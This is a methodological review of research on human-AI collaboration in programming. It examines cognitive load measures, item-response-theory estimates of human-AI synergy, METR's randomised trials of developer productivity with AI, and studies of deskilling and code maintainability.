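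The EEG studies and the vibration test also measured how intense the work was rather than the total effort. CentaurEval's single rating did not separate the two.

Finally, the instruments measure different things. Reaction times show how much attention a person has left, regardless of what used the rest. NASA-TLX includes ratings of frustration and of how successful the person felt. Someone can therefore have little attention to spare and still rate the work as easy because it went well, without either measurement being wrong.

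Researchers can describe even the same signal differently. Schutz and colleagues call the theta/alpha ratio cognitive load, while Burelli and colleagues mostly describe a lower ratio as reduced cognitive engagement. Reduced load sounds better than reduced engagement, but the ratio alone can't show which has happened.

### Why lower load is not always better

Lower load may only mean that the person has stopped checking the AI's work, and load can also rise for good reasons. Schutz and colleagues found that load was higher when students worked on their own projects than on unfamiliar code, and suggest that students cared more about their own projects and so put more effort into them. Burelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Ningzhi Tang and others in which programmers who knew that code came from an AI had a higher workload but also checked and repaired the code better.

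The blink rates that Burelli and colleagues recorded also suggest that low load can be a good or a bad sign. More blinking in the middle of the task went with better code when students worked without AI, but with worse code when they used it. If frequent blinking reflects low load, students who blinked more may have found the task easy when working alone but paid too little attention when using ChatGPT. These are correlations in a small sample, so this explanation is only a possibility.

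Load is therefore most informative alongside a measure of how well the person did. Suppose programmers review an agent's code that contains ten planted errors:

| | Average NASA-TLX score | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Original review screen | 60 | 8 |
| Screen A | 40 | 8 |
| Screen B | 40 | 4 |

Screens A and B reduce reported load equally, but only screen A makes the job easier without making the review worse. A study that measured only reported load would rate them the same.

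By this standard, the existing results are hard to judge. White and colleagues found higher load and no better comprehension, but their quiz could hardly have shown an improvement. Burelli and colleagues found signs of lower load, and in the analyses that included workload ratings, AI made no significant difference to a student's chance of an above-average score. However, they didn't test whether the students understood the code ChatGPT had written. Planting errors in each student's finished program, as Oertel and colleagues did, would show whether the lower load came with weaker understanding.

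## Separating joint problem-solving from copying the AI's answer

A programmer who accepts an AI's code without checking it can score as well as one who works the problem out with the AI, if the code is right. Neither a team's score nor its cognitive load shows which happened. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) try to separate copying from joint problem-solving statistically in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and wrote no code, so the study is relevant here for its method.

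Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the gain from the joint process that neither party's own contribution can explain. This includes both working out an answer together and judging well when to accept the AI's answer. Their main synergy figures measure augmentation, which compares the team with the person alone.

### The same questions for people, AI and teams

The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which recruited people online to answer questions from MMLU, a widely used test for language models. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers assigned the chatbot and the subject of the questions at random, and paid $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. Participants could not copy and paste the question, so they had to retype it or put it in their own words. About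 half had to answer each of the nine questions themselves before opening the chat.

Riedl and Weidmann analysed data covering 667 people, 396 questions and 11,008 answers. Chang and colleagues had also asked each model every question 50 times without a person involved, which shows how often the AI alone gets each one right.

### Item response theory

Someone who gets six out of nine questions right may be good at the subject or may have had easy questions. Item response theory, a method developed for exams, estimates ability and difficulty separately. It places both on one scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

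Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses this formula to predict which benchmark tasks a coding agent will solve.

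The method can compare people who answered different questions, as long as their sets of questions overlap. In this study, about five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with AI. Riedl and Weidmann use a Bayesian version, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average when there is little evidence about a person or question.

Their main equation gives each person two abilities:

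- Alone: Pr(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = logit⁻¹(θᵢ − βⱼ)
- With AI: Pr(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = logit⁻¹(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

The symbols mean:

- Yᵢⱼ is 1 if person i answers question j correctly and 0 if not.
- θᵢ (theta) is the person's solo ability.
- κᵢ (kappa) is the person's collaborative ability, meaning how well they do with the AI.
- βⱼ (beta) is the question's difficulty for people working alone.
- γⱼ (gamma) is the change in difficulty when people have the AI, and is negative if the question becomes easier.
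- logit⁻¹(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the formula above, which turns a difference into a probability.

κ includes the AI's help as well as the person's skill in using it. Riedl and Weidmann call κ − θ the person's boost.

Suppose Anna and Ben, two invented participants, face a question with β = 1.5 and γ = −0.5:

| | θ | κ | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 62% |
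| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 38% |

Alone, Anna and Ben are both one unit below the question's difficulty. With AI, the difficulty falls to 1.0, which puts Anna half a unit above it and Ben half a unit below. Anna gains 35 percentage points from the AI and Ben only 11, a difference that a solo test could not detect.

On an easier question, with β = −0.5 and the same γ, Anna would go from 73% to 92%. She gains only 19 percentage points because she has less room to improve, but her boost is still 1.0. Raw percentages would make her look like a worse collaborator on easy questions.

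### How well the AI does alone

People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. After accounting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. They also report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which would be synergy in the usual sense.

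That second result depends on how the AI took the test. The scores of 71% and 39% match a version in which the model had to reply with a single letter. The participants' chatbots could write out their reasoning, and Chang and colleagues also tested the models that way. Weighting their results for each subject by its number of questions gives these averages:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
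| AI alone, one letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free to write | 87% | 64% |
| Person who went straight to the chatbot | 78% | 69% |

Compared with GPT-4o working alone, synergy is about 7 points if the model can answer only with a letter, but −9 points if it can write freely. With Llama, synergy falls from about 14 points to 5. The free-text baseline is fairer because participants used the chatbots in that form, and on that baseline GPT-4o did better alone than with these participants.

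One reason is that people often gave the chatbot an incomplete question. Chang and colleagues looked at wrong team answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. In those conversations, GPT-4o had given the correct answer only 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time, and a wrong answer 21% of the time. Participants had often asked it a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number needed for the calculation.

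### Gains on questions the AI could not solve

If people only copied the AI, they should gain nothing on questions it gets wrong. Riedl and Weidmann therefore split the questions by whether the AI alone was right more than half the time. Working with the AI raised participants' log-odds of answering correctly by 1.40 on the questions it usually got right and by 0.80 on the others. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone, those gains would raise the chance to 80% and 69%, respectively.

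The gain of 0.80 is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because the split again uses the one-letter scores. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time when limited to a letter and 85% when free to write. In a chat, it could therefore solve many of the questions that the split counts as beyond its ability, and participants could copy its answers.

Other data from Chang and colleagues suggest that most corrections did come from the AI. In a pilot, participants changed 66 answers from wrong to right after using the chatbot, and 63 of the new answers matched the chatbot's. Participants may still have contributed by asking questions that led the AI to the right answer, but their last step was usually to accept its answer.

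A team's correct answer is better evidence of joint work when the AI was right in fewer than 10% of its 50 free-text attempts at the question. In the conversations that led to such answers, the chatbot had given the right answer in 49% of those with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama. The participant's wording may have helped it, but selecting successful conversations also favours those in which the AI was right by chance. In the other conversations, the participant chose the right option without getting it from the AI.

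### Advice without a conversation

As a control, Riedl and Weidmann analysed an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which people received AI advice but could not reply to it. Participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI showed its answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation. Its answers were the same for everyone, so Riedl and Weidmann knew when participants had seen wrong advice.

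| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Team minus people alone, AI right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Team minus people alone, AI wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The teams showed synergy on all three tasks, but they did worse than people alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. Their overall gain came from accepting correct advice. Bansal and colleagues had already found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

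The total effect of such advice depends on how often the AI is right. It breaks even when:

AI accuracy × gain when right = (1 − AI accuracy) × loss when wrong

For the book reviews, the break-even accuracy is 10.9 / (6.3 + 10.9), or about 63%. If people kept reacting to advice in the same way, an AI with lower accuracy would make them worse at the task. The break-even accuracy is about 54% for the beer reviews and 37% for the logic questions.

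The teams also missed most of the possible synergy. Someone who took the AI's answer whenever it was right, and otherwise answered as people alone did, would score 85.5% on the logic questions, 20.5 points above the AI alone. The teams scored only 4.3 points above the AI alone, or 21% of the possible gain. On the reviews, they achieved 36% and 38% of the possible gain.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation makes the difference, since people who could talk to the AI gained even where it failed on its own. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "failed" means something different in each dataset. Participants in the advice experiment saw a wrong answer, while in the chat study the AI had done badly on a test with one-letter answers and may still have given the right answer in conversation.

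The two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. In the advice experiment, some people worked alone and others worked with AI, so Riedl and Weidmann could not fit their main equation and used related models instead. The control shows that their general approach doesn't always find joint problem-solving, but it can't isolate the effect of conversation.

An experiment could separate joint problem-solving from copying by showing everyone the chatbot's first answer to the same questions and letting a random half continue the conversation. If that half did better than the others on questions where the first answer was wrong, the conversation would be the cause.

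### Choosing an answer and finding a new one

Riedl and Weidmann count choosing well between two answers as synergy, but it is not joint problem-solving in the ordinary sense.

One of their tests comes from information theory. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two sources reveal about an outcome into information unique to each, information they share, and synergistic information available only from both together. Riedl and Weidmann applied this to participants who had first answered each question on their own. The two sources were whether that first answer was right and whether the AI usually got the question right, and the outcome was whether the final answer was right. They found a positive amount of synergistic information.

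As they point out, people who sometimes copy the AI and sometimes keep their own answer, with no idea which is better, would also produce this result. They therefore examined 1,395 cases in which only one of the two sources was right, and added two rates:

- how often people kept their own answer when it was right
- how often they adopted the AI's answer when it was right

Someone who blindly copies the AI 60% of the time would keep 40% of their own right answers and adopt 60% of the AI's right answers, so the two rates sum to 1. Copying blindly at any other rate gives the same sum. The participants' actual sum was 1.47, so they seem to have known fairly well when to trust the AI over themselves.

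However, this test also uses the AI's one-letter scores to classify it as right or wrong on each question. A chatbot that wrote out its reasoning could have confirmed a participant's right answer on a question where the test counts the AI as wrong. A participant who blindly copied the chatbot would then seem to have shown good judgement. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for having only one AI classification per question, and the result barely changed. Researchers could also repeat the test using the answer each participant actually saw, because Chang and colleagues published the conversations.

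Their strictest test does use the free-text scores. For each person and question, a further model estimates p, the person's chance of being right alone, and a, the AI's. It compares the team with two benchmarks:

- the more accurate partner: max(p, a)
- at least one partner right: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)

If p is 30% and a is 40%, the first benchmark is 40% and the second is 58%. The second is the score of a team that always picks a right answer when either partner has found one, assuming their errors are independent. This is the most a team can achieve by choosing between two finished answers. The limit of about 20% for CentaurEval is the same kind of maximum, but the second benchmark applies to each person and question.

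On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, teams beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.9 to 8.1. For people one standard deviation above average in collaborative skill, the model predicts a score 7.0 points above the second benchmark, with an interval of 0.2 to 13.5.

This is the paper's best evidence that some people and chatbots solved problems together, but the effect could be close to zero. A conversation also gives the AI more than one attempt. An AI with a 40% chance of being right on each attempt has a 64% chance of being right at least once in two independent attempts. A participant who just asks again and recognises the right answer could therefore beat the second benchmark without adding any ideas.

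### Whether collaborative ability is a trait

Riedl and Weidmann argue that skill at working with AI is a trait separate from skill at working alone. A statistical model with separate solo and collaborative abilities for each person was clearly better at predicting unseen answers than a model with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, so solo ability accounted for about 12% of the variation in collaborative ability (0.34² ≈ 0.12).

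That correlation is hard to estimate precisely because each person answered only three questions alone. Someone with a 55% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right 17% of the time and all three wrong 9% of the time. The typical uncertainty about a person's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the estimated spread between people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore make no claims about individuals. For the same reason, it means little that none of the 667 participants had a clearly negative boost.

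In a subset with six solo questions per person, the correlation was 0.64, so solo ability would account for about 41% of the variation. These participants also wrote down their own answer before opening the chat, which may have raised the correlation. The abilities still appear distinct, but how distinct is uncertain.

The variance in people's ability was also 59% lower with AI than without it, and people with low solo ability gained the most. Copying would have a similar effect, since people who all copied the same chatbot would get the same score.

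In the strictest model, an extra unit of solo ability added only 0.46 units when people had AI. Collaborative skill helped slightly more on questions that the AI tended to get right. This skill therefore seems to be more about getting correct answers from the AI and accepting them than about correcting its mistakes.

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people are better at considering what the AI knows and needs to be told. GPT-4.1 rated each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this. Each additional point was associated with a gain from AI that was 0.65 log-odds larger, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 1.26 and included zero under some other reasonable assumptions. Greetings and requests for the AI to explain itself also counted toward the ratings, so they may partly measure politeness or good prompting. Teaching a random half of participants to consider what the AI knows would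 test whether doing so helps.

A trait should also persist across situations. Each participant worked in one session, on one subject, with one chatbot, so the study can't show whether someone who works well with AI on physics would do so on mathematics, let alone on code.

### Order, guessing and older models

Everyone worked alone before working with AI, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. To check this, Riedl and Weidmann looked at participants who also answered the later questions alone before opening the chat. These participants did slightly worse on those answers than on the first three questions, which suggests tiredness and would mean that the study slightly underestimates the benefit of AI. But they knew they would answer each question again with the chatbot, so they may have tried less hard. Either way, order is unlikely to explain gains of 16 and 24 points,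 although randomising it would remove the doubt.

The multiple-choice format is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to programming. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Someone who recognises that the AI's answer is wrong and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time without solving the problem. Such guesses could explain some of the small gain on questions that both partners would probably get wrong. Guessing would matter much less in coding, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

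GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are also far behind current models. Chang and colleagues already used a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, to help find faulty questions. A current model would probably answer so few questions incorrectly that researchers could hardly test how teams do when the AI is wrong.

But a better model doesn't ensure that people use it well. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice, doctors assisted by GPT-5.4 still did worse than leading models alone. The doctors copied too little from the assistant. If they had included every recommendation it gave them, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and the assistant's own.

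### What a coding version would need

A study first needs the AI's success rate on each participant's task when it works alone. CentaurEval's data can't provide this because its agents and participants worked on different versions of the same problems. A coding study should have the agent attempt each participant's exact task many times, with the same tools and the same freedom to reason and run code. The one-letter scores show how much restricting the AI during testing can distort the result.

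The AI's success rate should also vary between tasks. CentaurEval kept only tasks on which the AI almost always failed, so there are few correct programs to copy. That makes a high team score easier to interpret, but these tasks can't show how people behave when the AI is right half the time, which is when judging its code matters most.

Each person would also need to do many tasks, and CentaurEval's participants did only two per condition. Someone who passes 30% of tasks in the long run would fail both of two tasks 49% of the time. With 20 tasks, the standard error of their pass rate would be about 10 percentage points, which is still imprecise but enough to begin distinguishing strong collaborators from weak ones.

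AI agents are much easier to measure this way than people are. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) applied item response theory to 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Because every run included all 500 tasks, it obtained a reliability of 0.99, where 1 means no measurement error. A person doing 20 tasks alone and 20 with AI, at up to an hour each, would need up to 40 hours. Ten-minute tasks would reduce that to less than seven hours but would resemble real software work less.

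Choosing tasks near each person's level would also help. In the basic model, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. A task that someone passes half the time provides about four times as much information as one they pass 7% of the time, which is roughly how often people working alone passed CentaurEval's hard tasks.

The study would also need many different tasks. The advice experiment had only 20 logic questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated them as a sample of all such questions, the team's 4-point lead over the better partner had an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. Recruiting more people would not have fixed this, because the uncertainty came from the choice of questions.

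One advantage of coding is that researchers can test unfinished work. They could save every version of the program and later run the hidden tests on each. If the agent's first version passed and the person submitted it unchanged, the person added little beyond the decision to accept it. If the first version failed but a later one passed after the person pointed out a requirement the agent had misread, researchers could give the original task to fresh copies of the agent, some with that remark and some without, and compare their pass rates.

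## Randomised trials on real software work and the loss of the no-AI baseline

Most of the experiments so far gave people tasks that researchers had chosen. Professional developers usually work on large projects they already know, where AI may help less. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in 2025 by randomly deciding, task by task, whether experienced developers could use AI. The developers took longer on tasks where they were allowed to use it. METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

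### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR paid them $150 an hour.

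Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed the task as work they wanted to do on the project.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss allowed or forbade AI for that task.
4. The developer did the work and submitted it, usually for another developer to review.
5. They reported how long they had spent, including any corrections after the review.

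On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1

A negative S means that developers finished sooner with AI. Everyone expected a negative result:

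| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be very small. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

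### Why the coin toss matters

Assigning tasks by coin toss avoids the selection problem in the SAP study, where developers may have used AI for their harder tasks. The toss is unrelated to a task's difficulty, so over many tasks the two groups of tasks should differ only in whether the developer could use AI. The trial also had a within-subject design.

METR's developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some studies of AI at work instead count lines of code or submitted changes, but developers with AI may write longer code or split one job into several, which would raise these counts without more work getting done.

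The result measures the effect of *allowing* AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In the labelled screen recordings, developers did not use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. They used it when it was forbidden in three of 54 recordings.

Randomisation supports a causal claim only about the developers, projects and tools in the trial. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The researchers say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

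The trial found negative augmentation in speed, but it can't measure synergy because it had no AI-alone condition. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of such a task right but left out tests or documentation that the project required. An agent that never produces an acceptable change has no completion time, so a study of synergy in speed would need a rule for unfinished work, like CentaurEval's one-hour penalty.

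### Believed speed and measured speed

After weeks of work with and without AI, developers still misjudged its effect on how long tasks took by 39 percentage points. But their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

Developers can't easily observe that difference, because they do each task only once, either with AI or without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. People's ratings of mental load can similarly differ from what instruments record. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible on screen.

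The 39-point gap is a good reason to distrust self-reported speed, but researchers can't correct later self-reports by subtracting it. It is an average for 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and developers who have since used agents for a year may judge the tools' effect on their speed more or less accurately.

### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one.

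| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that the returning developers went from losing time to saving it, but both of the newer intervals include zero, and six of the original 16 developers are missing from the comparison. The new recruits' estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers', which is a little surprising because some of their projects were smaller and newer, and the first trial's findings would suggest a larger benefit on such projects. With intervals this wide, the difference could easily be due to chance.

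The more serious problem is that the trial missed some developers and tasks because people didn't want to work without AI. A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

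A coin toss can't correct for this, because the selection happens before the toss. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five, an average of 35%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks with large savings, the trial receives five small savings and one large one:

(5 × 10% + 1 × 60%) / 6 ≈ 18%

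The trial would be right about the six tasks it received and wrong by almost half about the developer's work.

After tasks were randomly assigned, some participants were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Task times also became difficult to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes while the developer fixes another bug, and the developer then spends ten minutes checking the result. If the same task takes 30 minutes by hand, it took a third longer with AI if the developer counts the agent's running time (40 minutes), or two-thirds less time if they don't (10 minutes).

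| Problem | Effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI decline to take part | Too small, if their expectations are right |
| Participants withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI | Too small, if AI would have helped most with those tasks |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, since keen AI users had less reason to join |
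| Participants abandon tasks when they can't use AI | Too small, if they abandon the slowest ones |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Too small if they count the waiting, too large if they ignore the time lost in switching between tasks |
| Developers write more tests or better code under one condition | Too small if they do so with AI, too large if without it |
| Developers choose different kinds of task because they have AI | Time saved may not match the value gained |

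METR (2026) considers the refusals and withheld tasks the most serious problems, and concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. It also believes developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those in early 2025. The other directions in the table follow from how each problem affects the comparison.

The case for a lower bound depends partly on developers' beliefs about where AI helps, and the first trial showed that such beliefs can be very wrong. If the developers who refused were equally mistaken, their absence would matter less. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, offers a partial check. AI reduced the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Their predictions therefore seem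 somewhat informative, though TFD gives no margin of error for the difference.

TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that the trial had lost half of all tasks and half of all developers, and that their savings were near the top of the range in the remaining data. This raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large saving, so 20% is not a best estimate. The true saving could still be higher, because the lost tasks could include savings larger than any the trial recorded.

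### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid the refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (May 2026), METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast. For three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

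A threefold speed-up means 67% less time, while the 18% saving among METR's returning developers is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The two figures come from different people, periods and questions. When AI changes which tasks people do, their speed can rise much more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends one hour of a 40-hour week using AI to make a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand, and AI doesn't affect the other 39 hours. Without AI, the same output would have taken 59 hours, so the researcher seems to work about 1.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the usual work, the value of the week's work has risen from 40 to 41 hours' worth, or 2.5%.

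METR had hoped that questions about value would give more realistic answers, but it still doubts the answers. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. That may mean they judge better, or that the earlier result influences them too much. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

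The answers were moderately consistent with one another, but that doesn't show they were accurate, since someone can be consistently wrong about AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative. If people who like AI were more likely to reply, the survey overrepresents the group that the trial lost, so the two are biased in opposite directions.

### Comparing two models when nobody will work alone

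Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of people working with agents. METR (2026) did this with transcripts of coding sessions in a February note, and calls the result a soft upper bound on the true benefit, partly because people take on some tasks only when AI makes them quick. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) adds that AI may save more time on the particular tasks people give it than on others of the same general kind. For both estimates, a person or a language model has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

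A newer design keeps random assignment but drops the no-AI condition. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, all participants had the same task of speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

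This works because the person-alone score cancels out when one augmentation is subtracted from another:

(E[team, new model] − E[person]) − (E[team, old model] − E[person]) = E[team, new model] − E[team, old model]

The pilot can therefore measure how much more one model helps than another without asking anyone to work unaided, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fixing the task also stops participants from withholding tasks they would hate to do by hand, and counting only active human time makes it clear how to time the work while an agent runs. The design is less realistic, however, since the 1.8 figure describes a single task whose result a computer can measure automatically.

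Even this comparison cannot be made for a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal records and interviews, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but that share is a judgement because METR had no similar company working without AI to measure against.

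### Who still works unaided, and how well

Any benchmark with a person-alone condition faces the same difficulty. CentaurEval set its own tasks, so participants couldn't withhold the ones they wanted AI for, but programmers who dislike working without AI could still decline to join. Those who agree may be unusually good without AI, or may not have learned to use it well, and either would make augmentation look smaller than it is among programmers in general. Researchers could at least report how many people withdrew after learning they would have to work alone, and how many gave up on the solo tasks.

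A loss of unaided skill is harder to measure than refusals, and it may also have lowered the solo scores of the daily AI users in CentaurEval. Suppose people alone pass 40% of a benchmark's tasks, the AI alone passes 50% and the team passes 60%. If the solo rate for people then falls to 30% because they are out of practice, augmentation rises from 20 points to 30, although the team does no better. Synergy stays at 10 points because the AI alone outscores people alone both before and after the drop. On CentaurEval, where synergy equals augmentation, the same loss would inflate both.

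The right baseline depends on the question. A company preparing for an AI outage wants to know how well its current staff would work without AI. Judging what AI has added to programming requires knowing how well the same people would work if they had never come to rely on it, which nobody can observe directly any more.

There is some evidence, from arithmetic and reading rather than code, that unaided performance can drop quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the next three problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. In a second experiment, which screened participants for ability and gave both groups a similar screen layout, the gap shrank to 71% against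 77%. This is probably the fairer estimate.

Participants took these tests immediately after losing access to the AI, so the results may reflect annoyance or a temporary loss of patience rather than lost skill. But even a temporary effect matters for within-subject experiments, in which some people work alone just after working with AI. Varying the order, as CentaurEval did, doesn't remove the problem. If working with AI first lowers a person's solo score by six points, and half the participants work with AI first, the average solo score is three points too low. Researchers can check for this by comparing the solo scores of people who worked alone first with those of people who worked alone second.

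### How easily other developers can extend the code

Pass rates and completion times don't measure how easy the code will be to change later. If AI makes code harder to change, a colleague who has to modify it a year later may use up part of the time the programmer saved. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI has this effect with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

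In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 of them with AI and 37 without. In the second, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new participants one of these programs to extend without AI. Those who extended code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 minutes for those who extended code written without it.

The 37-minute difference favoured the group with AI-assisted code but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Individual times overlapped almost completely, and a randomly chosen person with AI-assisted code would have been faster than one from the other group only about 54% of the time. Code quality didn't differ significantly either, according to an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow.

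Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI had made the code harder to extend, but they could have missed a moderate effect. They had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Only a third of the people assigned to this phase submitted a working program. If difficult code made some of the others give up, the completion times would not reflect that. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates.

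The no-AI baseline was already weakening in the first phase, in late 2024. To discourage cheating, the researchers let people who preferred AI use it and drew the no-AI group from the remaining volunteers. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI, but this comparison isn't randomised, and the AI group contained more Java beginners. The second phase had almost no habitual AI users, so it doesn't show how well people who now depend on AI would extend someone else's code by hand. Borg and colleagues suggest that theirs may be one of the last large samples of developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected.

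The quality score also doesn't account for how much code people added, because it averages over files. Four people in the AI group added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody in the other group added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library, and received the second-highest quality score of the phase. Each file may be easy to read, but there is far more code to maintain. Coding agents, which these participants hardly used, can routinely produce this much code.

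Evidence from companies suggests that with agents, some of the extra work appears sooner, when colleagues review the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared changes over time at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different dates. Both code assistants and agents made developers more productive at writing code, but output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Firms choose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it shows that trials should count reviewers' time as well as developers'. If an agent saves a developer 60 minutes on a change but adds 20 minutes to the review, the team saves 40 minutes, while a study that times only the developer will report 60.
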